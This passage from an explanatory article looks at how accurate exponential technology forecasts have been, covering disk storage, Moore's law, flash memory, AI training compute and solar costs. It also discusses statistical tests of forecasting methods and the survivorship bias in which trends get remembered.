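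Kryder and Kim still got their main conclusion right. They expected disks to remain cheaper than any rival in 2020, and in 2025 flash storage cost about six times as much per bit as disk, according to a Western Digital presentation described on DSHR's Blog. A forecast of which technology will be cheapest can be right despite a large error in the growth rate if competing technologies also improve less than expected.

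### Transistor counts

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over a decade, this change reduces the expected growth from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. The commonly quoted doubling time of 18 months refers to computing speed, according to Farmer and Lafond.

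The version of Moore's law with a two-year doubling time has held for about 50 years. Intel's first microprocessor had roughly 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor consists of two chips with 104 billion transistors each, so the number per chip doubled every 2.1 years on average.

Moore's law lasted partly because smaller transistors were also faster, cheaper and more efficient, so each generation gave customers several reasons to upgrade. The industry also planned around the trend. Chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of the density they expected to reach, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the schedule. Coffman and Odlyzko describe Moore's law as a product of technology, economics and sociology, not a law of nature.

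The number of transistors on a chip can also grow 1,000-fold without anyone buying more chips. The best commercial solar panels already convert almost a quarter of the sunlight they receive into electricity, so their output per square metre can never grow even fivefold. Solar production therefore has to grow mainly through the sale of more panels.

Some closely related trends ended. Processor clock speeds doubled about every two years in the 1990s and reached 1.5 gigahertz in 2000. At that pace they would have passed 6,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz. Around 2005, shrinking transistors stopped saving enough power to offset higher speeds, so faster chips would have overheated.

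Flash memory also stopped improving in the usual way when manufacturers could no longer shrink its cells. They began storing more bits in each cell, but with diminishing returns. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues explain that a second bit doubles a cell's capacity, while a sixth adds only 20%. From 2011 manufacturers increasingly stacked cells in layers instead, and capacity kept growing. Kryder and Kim had expected flash to reach its limits before 2020.

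### Computing power for AI

In 2018, the company OpenAI measured how much computation researchers were using to train the best-known AI models. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before then. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012.

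Part of this growth came from researchers adopting graphics chips and then using many at once, a change they could make only once. Few trained models on graphics chips before 2012. Most results from the next two years used one to eight chips. The largest projects then used 10 to 100, and later many more. Going from one chip to 100 costs far less than going from 10,000 to a million.

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought growth could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If spending had grown tenfold a year from $5 million, one training run would have needed the whole $1 trillion after just over five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed that by only about a year.

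Growth did slow, though it remained very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research group updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of 4.2 times a year after about 2018 and dated the slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019, so the trend may already have been ending when OpenAI described it.

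Epoch AI expects current AI trends to continue through 2030 but has identified reasons they might slow. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Companies have also been training their models for about 40% longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs will reach a useful limit of about nine months around 2027.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly too. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Once training runs stop getting longer, the largest run's share of new chips would have to double every year for its total computation to keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies to become tied to total chip production within a few years.

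The table compares the error in each doubling time with the error in the quantity. For AI, it extends OpenAI's trend from 2020 to 2026, which OpenAI did not do.

| Projection | Period | Assumed doubling time | Actual doubling time | Quantity too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World nuclear capacity | 1975–2000 | 4.7 years | 13 years | 10 times |
| US internet traffic | 1996–2000 | 100 days | 11 to 13 months | 1,100 to 1,900 times |
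| Capacity of a two-disk drive | 2009–2020 | 2.1 years | about 9 years recently (density) | 20 times |
| AI training computation | 2020–2026 | 3.4 months | 5.2 months | about 160 times |

The AI forecast has the smallest error in the doubling time but the second-largest error in the quantity, because it spans 21 assumed doublings in six years. The nuclear forecast spans only five in 25 years.

### Tests across many technologies

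Individual cases can't show how often trend forecasts fail, but researchers have tested cost forecasts on much larger samples. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting formulas on 62 technologies by making forecasts from past dates. According to Farmer and Lafond, the learning curve roughly tied for first with a formula that assumes costs decline steadily over time.

In the data that Farmer and Lafond used to test their error formula, costs fell by about 39% a year for transistors and 44% for hard disks, but by only 5% to 10% for most chemicals. The technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically, so a forecast from a rapid trend needs a wider margin of error.

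They expected the price of solar panels, 82 cents per watt in 2013, to keep falling by about 10% a year, reaching 25 cents in 2025. The actual 2025 price was 9 cents, or about 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars. This is within their 95% range, but that range is wide, running from 5 cents to $1.20.

Hard disks are a harder test of Farmer and Lafond's method. With the volatility they measured for disk costs, the method gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 2.5 for a four-year forecast. The sevenfold gap that opened between 2010 and 2014 is slightly more than two standard deviations, so the method would have given the end of Kryder's law a chance of a few percent.

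Other researchers have scored large collections of published forecasts. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. In 2018 Kott and Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them fairly accurate overall. But these studies mostly scored whether a predicted development had happened. A forecast that solar power will become a major energy source could count as correct even if its production figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

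Nobody appears to have tested production forecasts on as large a scale as cost forecasts. Nagy and colleagues found that the production of many technologies had grown roughly exponentially, but this finding doesn't show how accurately forecasters could have extrapolated that growth. Tsai and colleagues searched 5,498 records for their review of trend extrapolation and concluded that no method is generally accepted as best.

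Magnetic tape provides one small test of a volume forecast. Tape shipments totalled 109 exabytes (millions of terabytes) in 2017, 12.9% more than the year before, and Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues extended that single year's growth rate to 2030. Their projection implies 255 exabytes in 2024, but manufacturers shipped 176.5, so it was 44% too high after seven years.

### Why remembered trends are a biased sample

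Moore's law is famous because it lasted. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, but that trend ended and few people remember it. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if it had continued, the country would have had 200 billion modems by 2000. Forecasters at the time projected slower growth of 25% to 30% a year. Their forecast appears to have been right for more than two decades, but it is also little known.

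Suppose 100 technologies each grow exponentially for ten years, and each has a 50% chance of continuing through any further decade. After another 40 years, about six of them are still growing exponentially. Each of the six still has only a 50% chance of lasting another decade, but someone who studies only those six will find 50 years of steady growth in every case and may conclude that exponential trends are very durable.

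Forecasts that fail badly also become famous, which biases the sample in the other direction. People still discuss the nuclear forecasts and the 100-day claim because the errors were so large and cost so much money. Most of the projections in this section were far too high, but that doesn't mean most growth forecasts are.

The statistical studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies mainly by whether data were available, and people are more likely to keep records for products that succeed. They also dropped 13 technologies whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Strong evidence of a past trend doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Hard disks ranked fifth out of 66 technologies for the statistical strength of their cost decline, ten places above solar panels, but their costs did not keep following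 the trend.

To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to follow every technology on a list made before anyone knew the outcome. Kryder and Kim made a small list of this kind in 2009, when they evaluated 13 new memory technologies and named two as the most likely to compete with hard disks by 2020. In 2020, the dominant storage technologies in cloud data centres were disks, flash and tape, as they had been in 2010.
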